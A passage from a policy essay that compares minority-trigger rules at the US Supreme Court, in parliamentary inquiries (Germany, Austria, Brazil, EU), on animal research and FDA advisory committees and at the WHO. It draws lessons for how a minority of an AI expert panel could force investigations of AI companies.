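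The memo's argument is the better one when members vote knowing little. It would apply better to an AI panel whose unsure members have not seen a company's test results than to a panel that has already studied them.

Stevens's point about workload is also weaker now. The Court heard about 180 cases a term in the early 1980s and now hears fewer than half as many under the same rule, partly because in 1988 Congress eliminated most of the appeals the Court was required to hear. The number of cases evidently also depends a great deal on what the justices want to hear. A regulator worried about too many inquiries therefore can't predict the number from the threshold alone.

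### When five justices want to drop the case

Four justices can get a case heard, but the Court can still dismiss it without deciding it, on the ground that it granted certiorari "improvidently". The Court has had this procedure since 1911. After a dismissal, the lower court's ruling stands as if the Supreme Court had never taken the case. The Court often has a good reason to dismiss, such as that the dispute has ended or that the full briefs show the case doesn't raise the question the justices wanted to answer. But five justices who never wanted the case could use the same procedure to dismiss it.

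Justice William O. Douglas argued in 1952 that only the justices who had voted to hear a case should vote on dismissing it, because otherwise the majority could make the rule of four meaningless. His proposal would prevent this, but it would also leave the decision to the justices least likely to admit that taking the case was a mistake.

Felix Frankfurter took nearly the opposite view. He refused to vote on the outcome of several cases that he thought the Court should never have taken, many of them injured workers' claims that depended on their particular facts. One was *Rogers v. Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1957), in which a railway labourer had been hurt while burning weeds beside a track. Frankfurter wanted to dismiss the case.

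John Marshall Harlan also thought the Court should not have taken the case. But he believed the rule of four obliged the justices who had opposed review to decide the case anyway, unless something had emerged that the Court had not known or fully understood when it granted review. A majority of the Court agreed with him about this obligation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rule of Four*.

Frankfurter was not persuaded. In another case that year he wrote that when the Court misuses its discretion in this way, "only the individual conscience remains". His complaint about wasted time was reasonable, but refusing to vote was a worse problem. If all five opponents of a hearing did so, the four who wanted it could end up deciding the case alone as well as bringing it before the Court.

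Dismissals are rare today, averaging just over one and a half per term, or about 2% of the cases the Court hears, according to American Inns of Court's *Improvident Grants*. This suggests that justices who oppose a grant usually accept Harlan's view, though it doesn't show how often four justices held back from granting a case because they expected a dismissal.

*Nonmajority Rules and the Supreme Court* (Revesz and Karlan, 1988) studies what happens when a majority of justices resists a minority's use of the rule of four or of the rule that lets three justices hold a petition. It also examines why these rules don't require a majority, given that a majority will finish the process they start. It finds that the justices' views on how far the rules extend were remarkably inconsistent. The Court did not openly discuss the three-vote rule until its 1985 term, so for years litigants were subject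 to a threshold they couldn't have known about.

### Four votes to hear a prisoner, five to keep him alive

Four justices can decide to hear a prisoner's appeal against a death sentence, but the full Court postpones an execution only if five agree. The prisoner can therefore be executed before the Court hears the case.

This happened in 1990, when Justice Brennan protested that a man would be executed "after the court has decided to hear his claim", in a dissent that The New York Times quoted in 2014. The Court had once granted stays of execution on four votes but had stopped by 1990, according to ABA Journal's *Stay of Execution Voting a Haunting Issue*.

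In 2007 four justices voted to postpone the execution of Luther Williams, who was challenging Alabama's method of lethal injection, but that was not enough and Alabama executed him. A month later the Court agreed to consider lethal injection in a Kentucky prisoner's case, then turned down Williams's petition because his death had made it moot, as Lawyers, Guns & Money's *belated liptak love* (2007) recounts. The following April the Court upheld Kentucky's method by seven votes to two, so a stay might have gained Williams only some months, though the Court couldn't have known that when it refused him one.

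The justices have sometimes used a "courtesy fifth", a vote for a stay from a justice who doesn't want to hear the case but respects the four who do. Dorf on Law's *The Life and Death Stakes of Supreme Court Informal Practices* (2014) describes this as a way of honouring the rule of four. It is unclear how reliable the practice is. John Roberts was noncommittal when senators asked him about it before he became Chief Justice. Thomas Goldstein, the publisher of SCOTUSblog, wrote that since Rehnquist's later years as Chief Justice, a fifth justice has always voted for a stay once four have formally voted to hear a case. The leading manual on the Court's procedure accepts that this might be true, but notes that no statute or rule requires it and that the votes are generally secret.

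A serious argument for requiring five votes to stay an execution is that four opponents of the death penalty could otherwise postpone one execution after another. Brennan and Thurgood Marshall allegedly agreed to vote for hearing every petition from death row, according to The New Republic's *Four out of Nine Ain't Bad*, and two more justices like them would have been enough to do this. Letting four votes stay an execution only when four justices have agreed to hear the case would meet most of this objection, because the stay would end with the Court's decision and the majority could decide the case quickly. Congress has not passed a law letting four votes stay an execution.

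### Voting with the result in mind

A justice who expects to be outvoted on a case may prefer that the Court not hear it, because the decision would turn a lower court ruling the justice opposes into a precedent for the whole country. Political scientists call a vote against hearing a case for this reason a defensive denial.

The justices and their clerks talk fairly openly about defensive denials. Stephen Breyer said in 2021 that he couldn't promise he had never thought about the eventual outcome. In a sample of 46 cases from Justice Harry Blackmun's papers, his clerks recommended a defensive denial in eight. Palmer and colleagues also cite a study that found 18 possible defensive denials among 1,891 cases from the 1982 term. They treat this rate of less than 1% as rare, but most petitions have no chance anyway, and 18 is about a tenth of the number of cases the Court was hearing each term.

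Justices can also be strategic in voting to hear a case. Several studies have found that justices who end up on the winning side were more likely to have voted to hear the case. The New Republic describes how a minority of four could move the law in small steps by looking for easy cases that at least one colleague would have to decide their way. Frankfurter's injury cases may have been an early example.

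Palmer and colleagues built a mathematical model to find which threshold leaves the least room for defensive denials. In the model, each justice independently ranks refusing a case, affirming the lower court and reversing it, and can predict how the Court would rule. In one example, three justices want to hear a case to affirm and one wants to hear it to reverse. The other five would rather refuse it, but four of them would affirm if they had to choose. The Court would affirm by seven to two, so the justice who wants to reverse votes against hearing the case, which leaves it one vote short of the four it needs.

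The model assumes that each justice honestly wants to hear 25% of petitions, which can be used to calculate how many cases the court would hear if everyone voted honestly. In the model, strategic voting could block a hearing for 12.7% of petitions under a rule of four and 4.3% under a rule of five. Palmer and colleagues conclude that a majority rule would do more to limit strategic voting, but this is misleading because a rule of five leaves far fewer hearings to block.

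| Votes needed | Petitions let in by honest voting | Petitions a defensive denial could block | Share of hearings at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 11.6% | 13% |
| 2 | 70% | 25.1% | 36% |
| 3 | 40% | 23.7% | 59% |
| 4 | 17% | 12.7% | 77% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.3% | 88% |

By this measure, a lower threshold makes strategic blocking harder, because more of the justices who want a hearing have to withhold their votes before the case fails. That finding is more believable than the percentages, which are too high for the real Court because justices can't always foresee the result and don't always act on it when they can.

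A minority also has to be big enough to use the trigger. For a couple of generations, the Court had a conservative majority but also four justices outside it who could force a case onto the docket, according to the lawyer Jeffrey Fisher in Simple Justice's *The Fourth Vote At SCOTUS* (2023). Since 2020 there have been only three liberals, one vote short. Four of the six conservatives can still take a case over the objections of the other five justices, so the rule now mostly helps factions within the majority rather than the Court's main minority.

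### Applying the rule to an AI panel

The Court lets a minority open a case but requires a majority to decide it, and that arrangement would suit an AI panel. So would Harlan's condition. If 20 experts start an inquiry, the other 40 should be able to stop it only because something new has come up, not because they still disagree. The panel should put this condition in writing, because its members would have less reason than the justices to follow an unwritten rule. Nine justices appointed for life must work together for years, so anyone who breaks such a rule can expect the others to remember it. That matters less to sixty experts on two-year terms. Even at the Court, the practice of granting stays on four votes lapsed without any change in a written rule.

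The stay problem also applies to AI investigations, because a company could delete the records of a test or release a model's weights before investigators can examine them. The members who can start an inquiry therefore need a way to preserve evidence while the inquiry is under way, even if stopping a release requires more votes.

A bigger difference is where the cases come from. The justices choose among disputes that lawyers have already argued and at least one other court has decided. The losing side brings the case to the Court, and the winning side can explain why the justices should decline it. An AI panel has no supply of prepared cases, so its members have to notice a problem themselves, often from public information, before they have anything to vote on.

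Refusing a case also tends to do less harm at the Court than refusing an investigation would on an AI panel. When the Court refuses a case, the lower court's decision stands, so somebody has already judged the matter, and an important legal question will usually come back, as lethal injection did within a month. If an AI panel doesn't investigate a model, perhaps nobody independent has judged it. This is a reason for such a panel to set its trigger below four ninths, if its members are reasonably good at recognising safe models.

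Brennan's hope of changing a fifth justice's mind applies only partly to the EU panel. All nine justices read the same briefs and hear the same argument, so the four have a real chance to persuade a colleague. Most of the panel's unsure experts would never see the documents a request produced.

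## How parliamentary minorities can force an inquiry

A quarter of the members of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, can force it to open an inquiry. A quarter of the inquiry committee can then make the committee question witnesses and demand files. Both rights are in written law, unlike the US Supreme Court's rule of four. A minority can go to court if the majority ignores these rights, but an opposition that falls just short of a quarter cannot count on either right.

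### One right to the inquiry and another to the evidence

Article 44 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, obliges the Bundestag to set up a committee of inquiry when a quarter of its members (158 of 630) ask for one. Under the Inquiry Committees Act (Bundestag, 2001), members still vote on the request, but they must approve it without delay and can't change its subject unless the applicants agree.

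Opponents can let a request pass by abstaining. In July 2024 the conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, wanted an inquiry into energy policy. Only the CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD voted for the request in committee, but it passed because others abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wahlprüfung, Immunität und Geschäftsordnung* (2024).

Committee seats are divided in proportion to the parties' strength in the Bundestag, so the governing majority normally controls the committee too. If the minority could only open an inquiry, the majority could then vote down every witness who might embarrass it. Section 17 of the Act prevents this by requiring the committee to take any evidence that a quarter of its members request, unless the request is unlawful or the evidence cannot be obtained.

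| What the minority wants | Members needed | Who decides if there is a dispute, or what limits the right |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | A quarter of the Bundestag | Federal Constitutional Court |
| Call a committee meeting | A quarter of the committee | Must fit the committee's timetable |
| Hear a witness or obtain files | A quarter of the committee | A judge of the Federal Court of Justice |
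| Appoint an investigator to collect and sift files | A quarter of the committee | Two thirds of those present choose the person |
| Challenge the government's refusal to hand over files | A quarter of the committee | Federal Constitutional Court |
| Detain a witness who refuses to testify | A quarter of the committee | A judge of the Federal Court of Justice, for up to six months |

The minority can insist on having an investigator, but it needs support from the other side to choose who it is. If the members can't agree within three weeks, the chair and deputy chair, who must come from different parties, choose together.

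Private companies must also hand over relevant evidence. The 2004 version of the Act capped the fine for refusing at €10,000, which would do little to deter a large AI company. But a quarter of the committee's members can also ask a judge to detain the person holding the evidence.

The courts have enforced the right to evidence. In 2018 an inquiry committee rejected two requests for files that the government had already given to the parliamentary panel overseeing the intelligence services. According to the law journal HRRS, a federal judge told the committee to vote on the requests and, if a quarter of the members still supported them, to approve them by at least a majority. It is odd for a judge to tell a majority how to vote, but under the Act the committee can gather evidence only by passing a resolution.

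A minority also needs good lawyers to base its requests on the right sections of the Act. In *Beweisantrag im parlamentarischen Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered a request that relied on the sections about private parties. The judge could not approve it under the section about public bodies, even though that section also requires those bodies to produce files.

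### An opposition of 127

After the 2013 election, the two largest groups in the Bundestag, the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD), governed together. The Left and the Greens, the only opposition parties in the Bundestag, had 127 of the 630 seats, 31 fewer than they needed to demand an inquiry.

The coalition voted down two bills that would have given minority rights to opposition parties whatever their size. Instead, it added a temporary section, 126a, to the Bundestag's rules of procedure. The section let any 120 members demand an inquiry and let the opposition members of a committee use the committee's minority rights together.

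The Left sued for a guarantee that the majority could not withdraw. In its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 May 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the constitution protects effective opposition, and added that the opposition must not depend on the majority's "benevolence" when it oversees the government. But the court rejected the Left's case.

The court reasoned that reserving rights for opposition parties would violate the equality of members, because a member of a governing party may also want to challenge the government. Lowering the threshold for everybody would avoid this problem, but the court noted that the constitution explicitly sets it at a quarter and that the framers chose that figure deliberately. It also denied that circumstances had changed enough to justify a new reading, since grand coalitions had been possible from the start.

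Kuhn (2020) complains that the ruling did little to clarify what the principle of effective opposition means in practice. The ruling's immediate effect was that the opposition had to rely on a rule that the majority could repeal at any time. The Constitutional Court would not enforce that rule, because the court enforces only rights that come from the constitution.

The temporary rule worked while the majority cooperated. According to an official count, the opposition requested three of the five inquiries in that parliament. The rule failed when the majority and the opposition disagreed about Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor whose leaks had led to an inquiry into surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA).

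The opposition wanted to question Snowden in Berlin. The committee's majority preferred a video link, but his lawyer replied that he was not available for that in Moscow. The opposition tried again in July 2014, and the majority refused again, according to the court decision on Omnilex (2016). In November 2016 a federal judge sided with the opposition. A panel of the Federal Court of Justice reversed the judge's decision in 2017. The two opposition members made up a quarter of the eight-member committee, but their parties did not hold a quarter of the seats in the Bundestag.

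A slightly lower threshold would have avoided this. The Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Gesetz über die Einsetzung und das Verfahren von Untersuchungsausschüssen des Landtags Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1984) requires only a fifth of the state parliament's members. A fifth of 630 is 126, so the opposition would have had one vote to spare. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Untersuchungsausschussgesetz* offers another solution, accepting a request from either a quarter of the members or two parliamentary groups from different parties.

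### Nine votes short

A quarter of the Bundestag's members can demand an inquiry. Three opposition parties won nearly half the seats in the 2025 election, but none of them can reach a quarter alone. The AfD is six seats short with 152, and the Greens and the Left are nine short with 149 between them. Either the Greens or the Left could reach a quarter with the AfD, but both refuse to rely on its votes.

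The divide extends across the whole parliament. In November 2026, the AfD's candidates to chair three committees again failed to win a majority, leaving the party without any committee chairs, according to the Bundestag's *AfD-Kandidaten bei Ausschussvorsitzwahlen gescheitert* (2026).

The Greens and the Left want to investigate how Jens Spahn, then health minister, bought masks during the pandemic. Suppliers' claims from the deals total roughly €2.3 billion. Particle.news' *Greens and Left Launch Confidential Push for Bundestag Mask Inquiry* reports that organisers planned to email all 630 members and collect signatures confidentially. Secrecy would let members of the governing parties show support without immediately angering their colleagues. An AI expert who depends on a company for research access might want the same protection.

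Weaker procedures have only partly filled the gap. Members who sent the government written questions about the masks said in a Bundestag paper that earlier answers had been missing, incomplete or evasive. In another Bundestag paper from 2025, all parties except the AfD, which abstained, backed a study commission on the pandemic. Such a commission can hear experts and former ministers but, unlike an inquiry committee, can't compel witnesses or demand files.

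Spahn appeared before the commission in December 2025. The Bundestag (2025) planned three rounds of 50 minutes, each giving the Greens seven minutes and the Left five for both questions and answers. The two parties that wanted an inquiry therefore had 36 minutes in all for Spahn and the other guests.

A threshold of a quarter can therefore be harder to reach than it looks, because the minority has to act together, which the German opposition can't. An expert panel is unlikely to be so divided, but researchers worried about extreme risks and researchers worried about discrimination may distrust each other's priorities. If a one-third rule requires 20 signatures, ten researchers from each group will not necessarily sign the same request.

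### Austria, Brazil and the European Parliament

In 2015, Austria gave a quarter of the members of its main chamber, the National Council, the right to start an inquiry. Until then, this had required a majority. A Green member recalled in a debate recorded by Parlament Österreich that her party had campaigned for the one-quarter threshold.

Brazil's constitution lets a third of the members of either chamber force an inquiry. The request must concern a specific matter, and the inquiry must have a time limit. In the European Parliament, a quarter of the members can request an inquiry under Article 226 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but the full Parliament decides whether to open one.

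| Chamber | Members needed | Must the inquiry open? |
|---|---|---|
| German Bundestag | 158 of 630 | Yes |
| Austrian National Council | 46 of 183 | Yes |
| Brazilian Senate | 27 of 81 | Yes |
| European Parliament | 180 of 720 | No, a majority decides |

The difference in the last row mattered after the 2014 LuxLeaks revelations about secret tax deals between Luxembourg and large companies. The Greens in the European Parliament collected signatures from more than a quarter of its members for an inquiry. The leaders of the political groups rejected the inquiry and proposed a special committee with weaker powers, which the Parliament approved. The right held by one-third of the EU's scientific panel has the same weakness, because the AI Office can refuse their request.

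Brazil's Supreme Court has enforced the minority's right to an inquiry against a reluctant presiding officer. In February 2021, more than the required 27 senators requested an inquiry into the government's handling of COVID-19. Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, did not open it, arguing that the middle of a pandemic was the wrong time. In April, Justice Luís Roberto Barroso ordered him to do so, and the full court upheld the order by ten votes to one. Once a request meets the constitution's conditions, the presiding officer can't refuse it because of its timing.

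The inquiry lasted six months and quickly produced new information. A Pfizer executive testified that the government had left the company's vaccine offers unanswered in 2020. A health ministry official described pressure to approve a purchase of Covaxin, an Indian vaccine, and the ministry suspended the contract within days. In October the committee voted seven to four to recommend charges against two companies and 78 people, including President Jair Bolsonaro.

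Brazil's prosecutor general did not charge Bolsonaro. A minority of senators could open the files but couldn't decide what prosecutors did with them. But in September 2025, another Supreme Court justice ordered the police to investigate on the basis of the committee's report.

### How majorities resist, and what stops them

A majority that can't block an inquiry may try to narrow it. German federal law forbids this unless the applicants agree or the Bundestag considers part of the subject unconstitutional. In the second case, the majority can initially exclude that part, but the Bundestag must open the inquiry into the rest, and the applicants can take the dispute to the Constitutional Court.

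German states have different rules on when an inquiry may depart from a minority's request. In Hesse, a minority has a right to an inquiry into the lawful parts of its subject if those parts preserve the essentials of the request, according to the Staatsgerichtshof Hessen's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Staatsgerichtshofs vom 22. Oktober 2025* (2025). The case probably arose from an AfD request for a coronavirus inquiry, on which the Hessischer Landtag (2024) had held a hearing with legal experts. The Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city-state's parliament, may alter the subject against the applicants' will only if the change is necessary for a fuller and truer picture and leaves the core intact.

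In 2020, Austria's Constitutional Court ruled that the government parties had no right to narrow an opposition request for an inquiry into alleged corruption. The opposition had made the request after the emergence of a secretly filmed video of a far-right politician in Ibiza.

Sometimes the majority has a better case for objecting. In July 2025 Austria's governing parties disputed the far-right Freedom Party's (FPÖ) request for an inquiry into both the treatment of critics of pandemic measures and the death of a senior justice official. In the debate (Parlament Österreich, 2025), one speaker asked the FPÖ to split the subject in two, partly so that the authorities would know which files to supply. The Green member Tomaselli found some of the links between the topics contrived, but did not think this justified rejecting the whole request. The Social Democrat Krainer said the FPÖ was entitled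 to an inquiry into COVID measures under the one-quarter rule. The dispute was about the request's wording, which is easier to fix than a lack of votes.

Delay is the simplest way for a majority to resist an inquiry, because members may lose interest and the evidence may disappear. Baden-Württemberg's law gives the state parliament two weeks to decide on a minority request if the applicants insist, which is easier to enforce than the federal requirement to act "without delay". A majority can also stall by failing to fill the committee's seats. In 2005, after party leaders in Brazil would not name members for an inquiry into gambling halls, the Supreme Court ordered the president of the Senate to appoint them himself.

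Even when a minority wins a vote on evidence, the government may refuse to hand it over. German ministers must explain a refusal in writing, and when they do supply files they must state whether the files are complete. A quarter of the committee can challenge a refusal in the Constitutional Court, but it may lose. For example, the NSA inquiry sought the list of search terms that German intelligence had used on the American agency's behalf. In a decision of 13 October 2016, which I-CONnect includes among that year's major cases, the court let the government keep the list secret, mainly to protect cooperation with foreign intelligence services. The government had allowed a former judge to inspect the list and report to the committee.

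The Ibiza inquiry in Austria did better. In March 2021 the Constitutional Court ordered the finance minister, Gernot Blümel, to hand over emails from his ministry. He had still not fully complied in May, so the court asked Austria's president to enforce the order. The ministry then delivered the material almost at once, but on paper and classified as secret. The two cases differ mainly in whose secrets were at stake. An AI company would probably argue that its model weights and security flaws are more like the American search terms than a minister's emails, and it would be right about some of the material.

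Finally, the majority can close an inquiry's hearings to the public. In 2009 the Bundestag's defence committee began an inquiry into a German-ordered air strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz in Afghanistan. It first agreed to question political and military leaders in public, but the majority dropped this rule in June 2010 (Riede and Scheller 2013, *Parlamentarische Untersuchungsausschüsse im Deutschen Bundestag*). The opposition had wanted the defence minister to face two officials whose accounts conflicted with his. Newspapers had published 83 articles about the inquiry in March, but coverage fell sharply once the hearings were closed, apart from a small rise when Chancellor Angela Merkel testified in public. The defence committee normally meets in private, so the minority had no general right to open hearings.

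An AI panel would normally meet in private, often for good reason. The minority would then lose the help of public pressure, so its right to obtain evidence would matter more.

The majority can sometimes block a demand that the law allows a minority to make. In the Austrian state of Carinthia, a quarter of an inquiry committee can demand more files, but under JUSLINE's *§ 13 K-UAG* the majority can stop the demand from taking effect by voting to dispute its connection with the subject of the inquiry. The majority must at least state this objection, whereas in an ordinary vote it could reject the demand without giving a reason.

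### Partisan theatre

Critics usually complain that minority inquiries exist to embarrass the government. In Germany, the opposition does request most inquiries. The Bundestag's *Oppositionelles Verhalten* (2022) lists 20 between 1990 and 2021, 13 of them requested by the opposition. The true number may be 12, because Riede and Scheller attribute the 1999 inquiry into secret donations to the CDU to the parties then in government. The list also appears to leave out inquiries by the defence committee.

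It doesn't record what the inquiries found. It also can't show how many would have failed under majority rule, because a majority sometimes accepts an inquiry that it would not have proposed. In one case, government and opposition parties jointly requested an inquiry into the withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to the Bundestag's *Einsetzung des 1. Untersuchungsausschusses der 20. Wahlperiode* (2022).

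Riede and Scheller tested the complaint by counting newspaper articles about 13 inquiries from 1990 to 2011. They found some form of media scandal in 11 of them. Coverage peaked when famous politicians testified, and journalists often showed little interest in the final reports.

This is good evidence that politicians use inquiries for publicity, but it does little to show that the inquiries are worthless, because a scandal may be deserved. One of the 11 examined the role of German intelligence in the American campaign against terrorism. In January 2007 Murat Kurnaz, a former Guantánamo prisoner who had grown up in Germany, told the committee in detail how he had been tortured. His account put pressure on the foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, to explain why Kurnaz had not come home sooner. Steinmeier denied that the United States had ever offered to release him.

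The same inquiry shows that majorities also engage in political theatre. The CDU/CSU defended Steinmeier while he was a minister from its coalition partner, the SPD. After the SPD chose him to run for chancellor, a leading CDU politician promised that he would get no mercy at his next hearing.

The Wirecard inquiry is probably the strongest German example of an inquiry exposing officials' conduct. Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion was missing. Three opposition parties obtained an inquiry into how the government and its financial regulator had dealt with the company. The inquiry's mandate from the Bundestag (2020) included whether officials had promoted Wirecard's interests abroad. The head of Germany's audit watchdog told the committee that he had traded Wirecard shares while his agency was looking into the company's auditors, and he lost his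 job.

The Wirecard case is closer to an AI investigation than most political scandals are, because it involved a private company with technical secrets and a regulator that had missed the warning signs. But the inquiry began after the company collapsed. Parliamentary inquiries nearly always examine something that has already gone wrong, so their record is little evidence of whether a minority is good at spotting dangers in advance.

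The right also belongs to any minority that is large enough, including one that most people distrust. Saxony's state parliament, for example, set up a coronavirus inquiry on an AfD motion. A rule that let the majority refuse requests it considered partisan would also have let it refuse the Wirecard inquiry, because governments usually consider opposition requests partisan. German law instead requires the request to fall within parliament's powers and have a definite subject, whatever the applicants' motives.

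Some of the benefit comes without an inquiry. The Constitutional Court noted in 2016 that a government that knows the opposition can force an inquiry may release information earlier to avoid one. Riede and Scheller also credit inquiries with a preventive effect, though they doubt that every inquiry is worth its cost. An official count of inquiries can't measure this effect because it leaves out those that were avoided.

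## How expert committees and weapons inspectors treat a dissenting few

Any of the 193 countries in the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of any other, but none did in the treaty's first 28 years. On paper, this right is far easier to use than the German opposition's right to an inquiry, which requires the support of a quarter of the Bundestag. Three other bodies give dissenting minorities different powers, and each design tends to fail differently.

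| Body | What a few members can do | Who has the last word | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US animal research committee | One member can send a proposal to the full committee | A majority at the meeting | Members don't read the proposal or don't speak up |
| US drug advisory committee | Put their votes and reasons on the public record | The regulator | The regulator stops asking |
| World Health Organization (WHO) emergency committee | Try to persuade the Director-General | The Director-General | The outcome depends on one person |
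| Chemical Weapons Convention | One country can demand an inspection | The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a council stop it | Nobody demands one |

### One member is enough

American research facilities covered by the Animal Welfare Act must have a committee review animal experiments before they begin. The committee has at least three members, including a vet and someone with no other tie to the facility. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* (2024), every member receives a list of proposed experiments and can read the full descriptions. Any member can call for a full committee review, in which case the experiment needs approval from a majority of the quorum present at a meeting.

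If nobody calls for a full committee review, the chair picks at least one qualified member to review the proposal. This reviewer can approve it, require changes or pass it to the full committee, but only the full committee can reject it.

The Public Health Service, which funds much of the country's medical research, has the same rule in its policy. According to the University of Mississippi's *Selection of Designated Reviewers*, a committee may leave a proposal to one reviewer only after all voting members have had a chance to call for a full review. The University of Maryland Eastern Shore's *Policy governing Full Committee Review (FCR) and Designated Member Review (DMR)* (2024) gives members five working days to request a full review in writing. Under Iowa State University's *Designated Member Review Following Full Committee Review* (2023), one member's objection can also keep a revised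 proposal before the full committee after the first meeting.

The rule allows some false alarms so that fewer warnings are missed. A needless request takes meeting time and delays an experiment, perhaps by a month if the committee meets monthly. If nobody speaks up about a bad proposal, animals may suffer for no good reason.

How well this works depends on how many members read the proposals. Suppose a committee has ten members, and each one who reads a proposal has a 30% chance of noticing a serious problem and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting a sound proposal. If all ten read each proposal and independently call for a review when they suspect a problem, the committee catches 97% of the bad proposals and needlessly reviews 65% of the sound ones. If only two read each proposal, those figures fall to 51% and 19%.

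The same one-member trigger would swamp a large panel with needless inquiries. If 60 members each independently suspected a safe model 10% of the time, at least one would call for an inquiry into 99.8% of safe models. The trigger suits a small committee that responds by holding an ordinary meeting.

There seem to be no national figures on how often members of animal research committees use this right, and the regulation doesn't require facilities to keep count. But many members seem to stay quiet. *Tough decisions about protocol review* (2017) describes a conference discussion between committee members and the two federal agencies that oversee them. Some in the audience worried about proposals that only one or two assigned reviewers had read thoroughly. They thought the system worked as intended only if every member read each proposal before deciding whether to call for a full review. The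 rules give members no criteria for that decision.

*Tough decisions about protocol review* also reports a study of committee meetings in which members brought up pain and distress 9.4 times per proposal, but alternatives to using animals only 0.3 times. Scientists, vets and outside members raised the most common topics in nearly the same order, although the law puts them on the committee to bring different views. Unpublished data from the same line of research showed that members were most likely to join in discussing a difficult topic, such as whether the benefits justified using animals, after an assigned reviewer had mentioned it.

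One explanation for this pattern is that members are reluctant to be the first to raise an awkward subject. Another is that assigned reviewers mention these subjects mainly when a proposal has an obvious problem, which the others then notice too. If reluctance is the reason, lowering the threshold to one doesn't remove it, because someone still has to go first.

Most members also work with the people whose experiments they would delay. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* cites earlier findings that personal and political dynamics among members strongly influence decisions. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* describes interviews with 28 committee members at four universities in western Canada. The interviews found a bias towards institutional or scientific interests and suggested that heavy workloads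 may affect reviews. The sample is small and Canadian, but the pressures are probably similar in the United States.

A member who loses the vote can still have their dissent recorded in the committee's inspection report. The committee inspects the facility's animal programme at least every six months, and its report must include any minority views. Federal inspectors can ask to see it. A defeated minority on the EU's AI panel has no such right to put its dissent before the regulator.

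### When the vote is only advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can convene a committee of outside experts, along with some patient, consumer and industry representatives, to advise it on a drug. It asks every member to vote, normally at the same time, so no one has to go first. Members then give their reasons for the record. By law the meetings are open to the public, with rare exceptions, so people can see when the FDA decides against the committee's advice.

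The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually follows its advisory committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action matched the vote in 262 (88%) of the 298 cases where they could compare the two. For new drugs, whether the two match depends on how long after the vote one checks.

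| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed one year later | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

By the later date the FDA had approved a third of the drugs that its advisers had opposed. The timing suggests that it overruled them less often than that. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, which is long enough for a company to produce new evidence. An earlier study of votes from 2008 to 2015, which followed each case for only a year, found that the agency went against its advisers 22% of the time and was more often the stricter of the two when they disagreed.

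A committee can also reverse itself when it votes again. The FDA took eight drugs back to a committee for a second vote, and in six cases the committee switched from opposing the drug to supporting it. The FDA approved all eight drugs.

Committee votes on safety measures for drugs already on sale are the closest parallel to an alert about an AI model. The FDA followed the committee's advice in 23 of 26 such cases. In the other three, the committee recommended a safety measure and the agency declined to take it.

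We can learn little about dissenting minorities from these figures, because Daval and colleagues recorded only which side won and counted a divided vote the same as a unanimous one. In 2018, for example, a committee supported the drug volanesorsen by 12 to 8, but the FDA never approved it. The eight dissenters may have persuaded the agency, or it may already have had doubts. When the FDA agrees with a committee, that doesn't prove the committee influenced it either. The advisers may have predicted the FDA's decision, or the FDA may have chosen its committees and questions to get the answer it wanted.

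The best-known disagreement is over aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it. Aaron Kesselheim, who co-wrote the voting study, resigned from the advisory committee in protest. The vote couldn't stop the approval, but it gave critics a public record they could use to challenge it. By approving the drug, the FDA risked exposing patients to a treatment that might not work. When it rejects a drug that its advisers support, it risks withholding a useful one. Because the vote is only advisory, the regulator chooses between these risks and has to answer for the result.

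A regulator can avoid such embarrassment by not consulting its committees. The FDA held 50 committee meetings in 2012, but only 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that more than half of new drugs went before a committee in 2010, but only 6% did in 2021. In February 2025 the FDA cancelled a March meeting at which its vaccine advisers would have discussed the next season's flu strains, and that summer George Tidmarsh, then its head of drug review, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs.

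*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a research review, interprets the voting study as showing that the FDA avoids reconvening its advisers before a controversial reversal to protect its reputation. The evidence for that motive is thin. Daval and colleagues mention the cost of preparing for a meeting and the disruption of the pandemic as other possible reasons for the decline. Whatever the motive, when new evidence arrived after a vote against a drug, the committee usually had no chance to consider it before the FDA approved the drug.

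Advisers who can't call their own meetings gain little from the right to be heard. Members of the EU's AI panel are in a better position because they can begin preparing an alert whenever they like.

### One official and a split committee

The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern, the organisation's formal alarm, even if its expert advisers disagree. Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General convenes an emergency committee to advise on whether an outbreak qualifies, but makes the final decision. A declaration comes with non-binding recommendations to governments, so it is more like an alert than an order.

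The committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020. Its members "expressed divergent views", according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020), and the chair told reporters that they had split almost evenly. The committee advised that the outbreak was not yet an international emergency but asked to meet again within days. China had 557 confirmed cases when the discussions ended on 23 January.

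The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, took their advice. He called the outbreak an emergency in China but not yet a global one (Scoop, *Coronavirus*, 2020), though he described the risk as very high. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases. He declared a global emergency that day because of the risk to other countries, not because of how China had handled the outbreak (Ravelo, *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency*, 2020).

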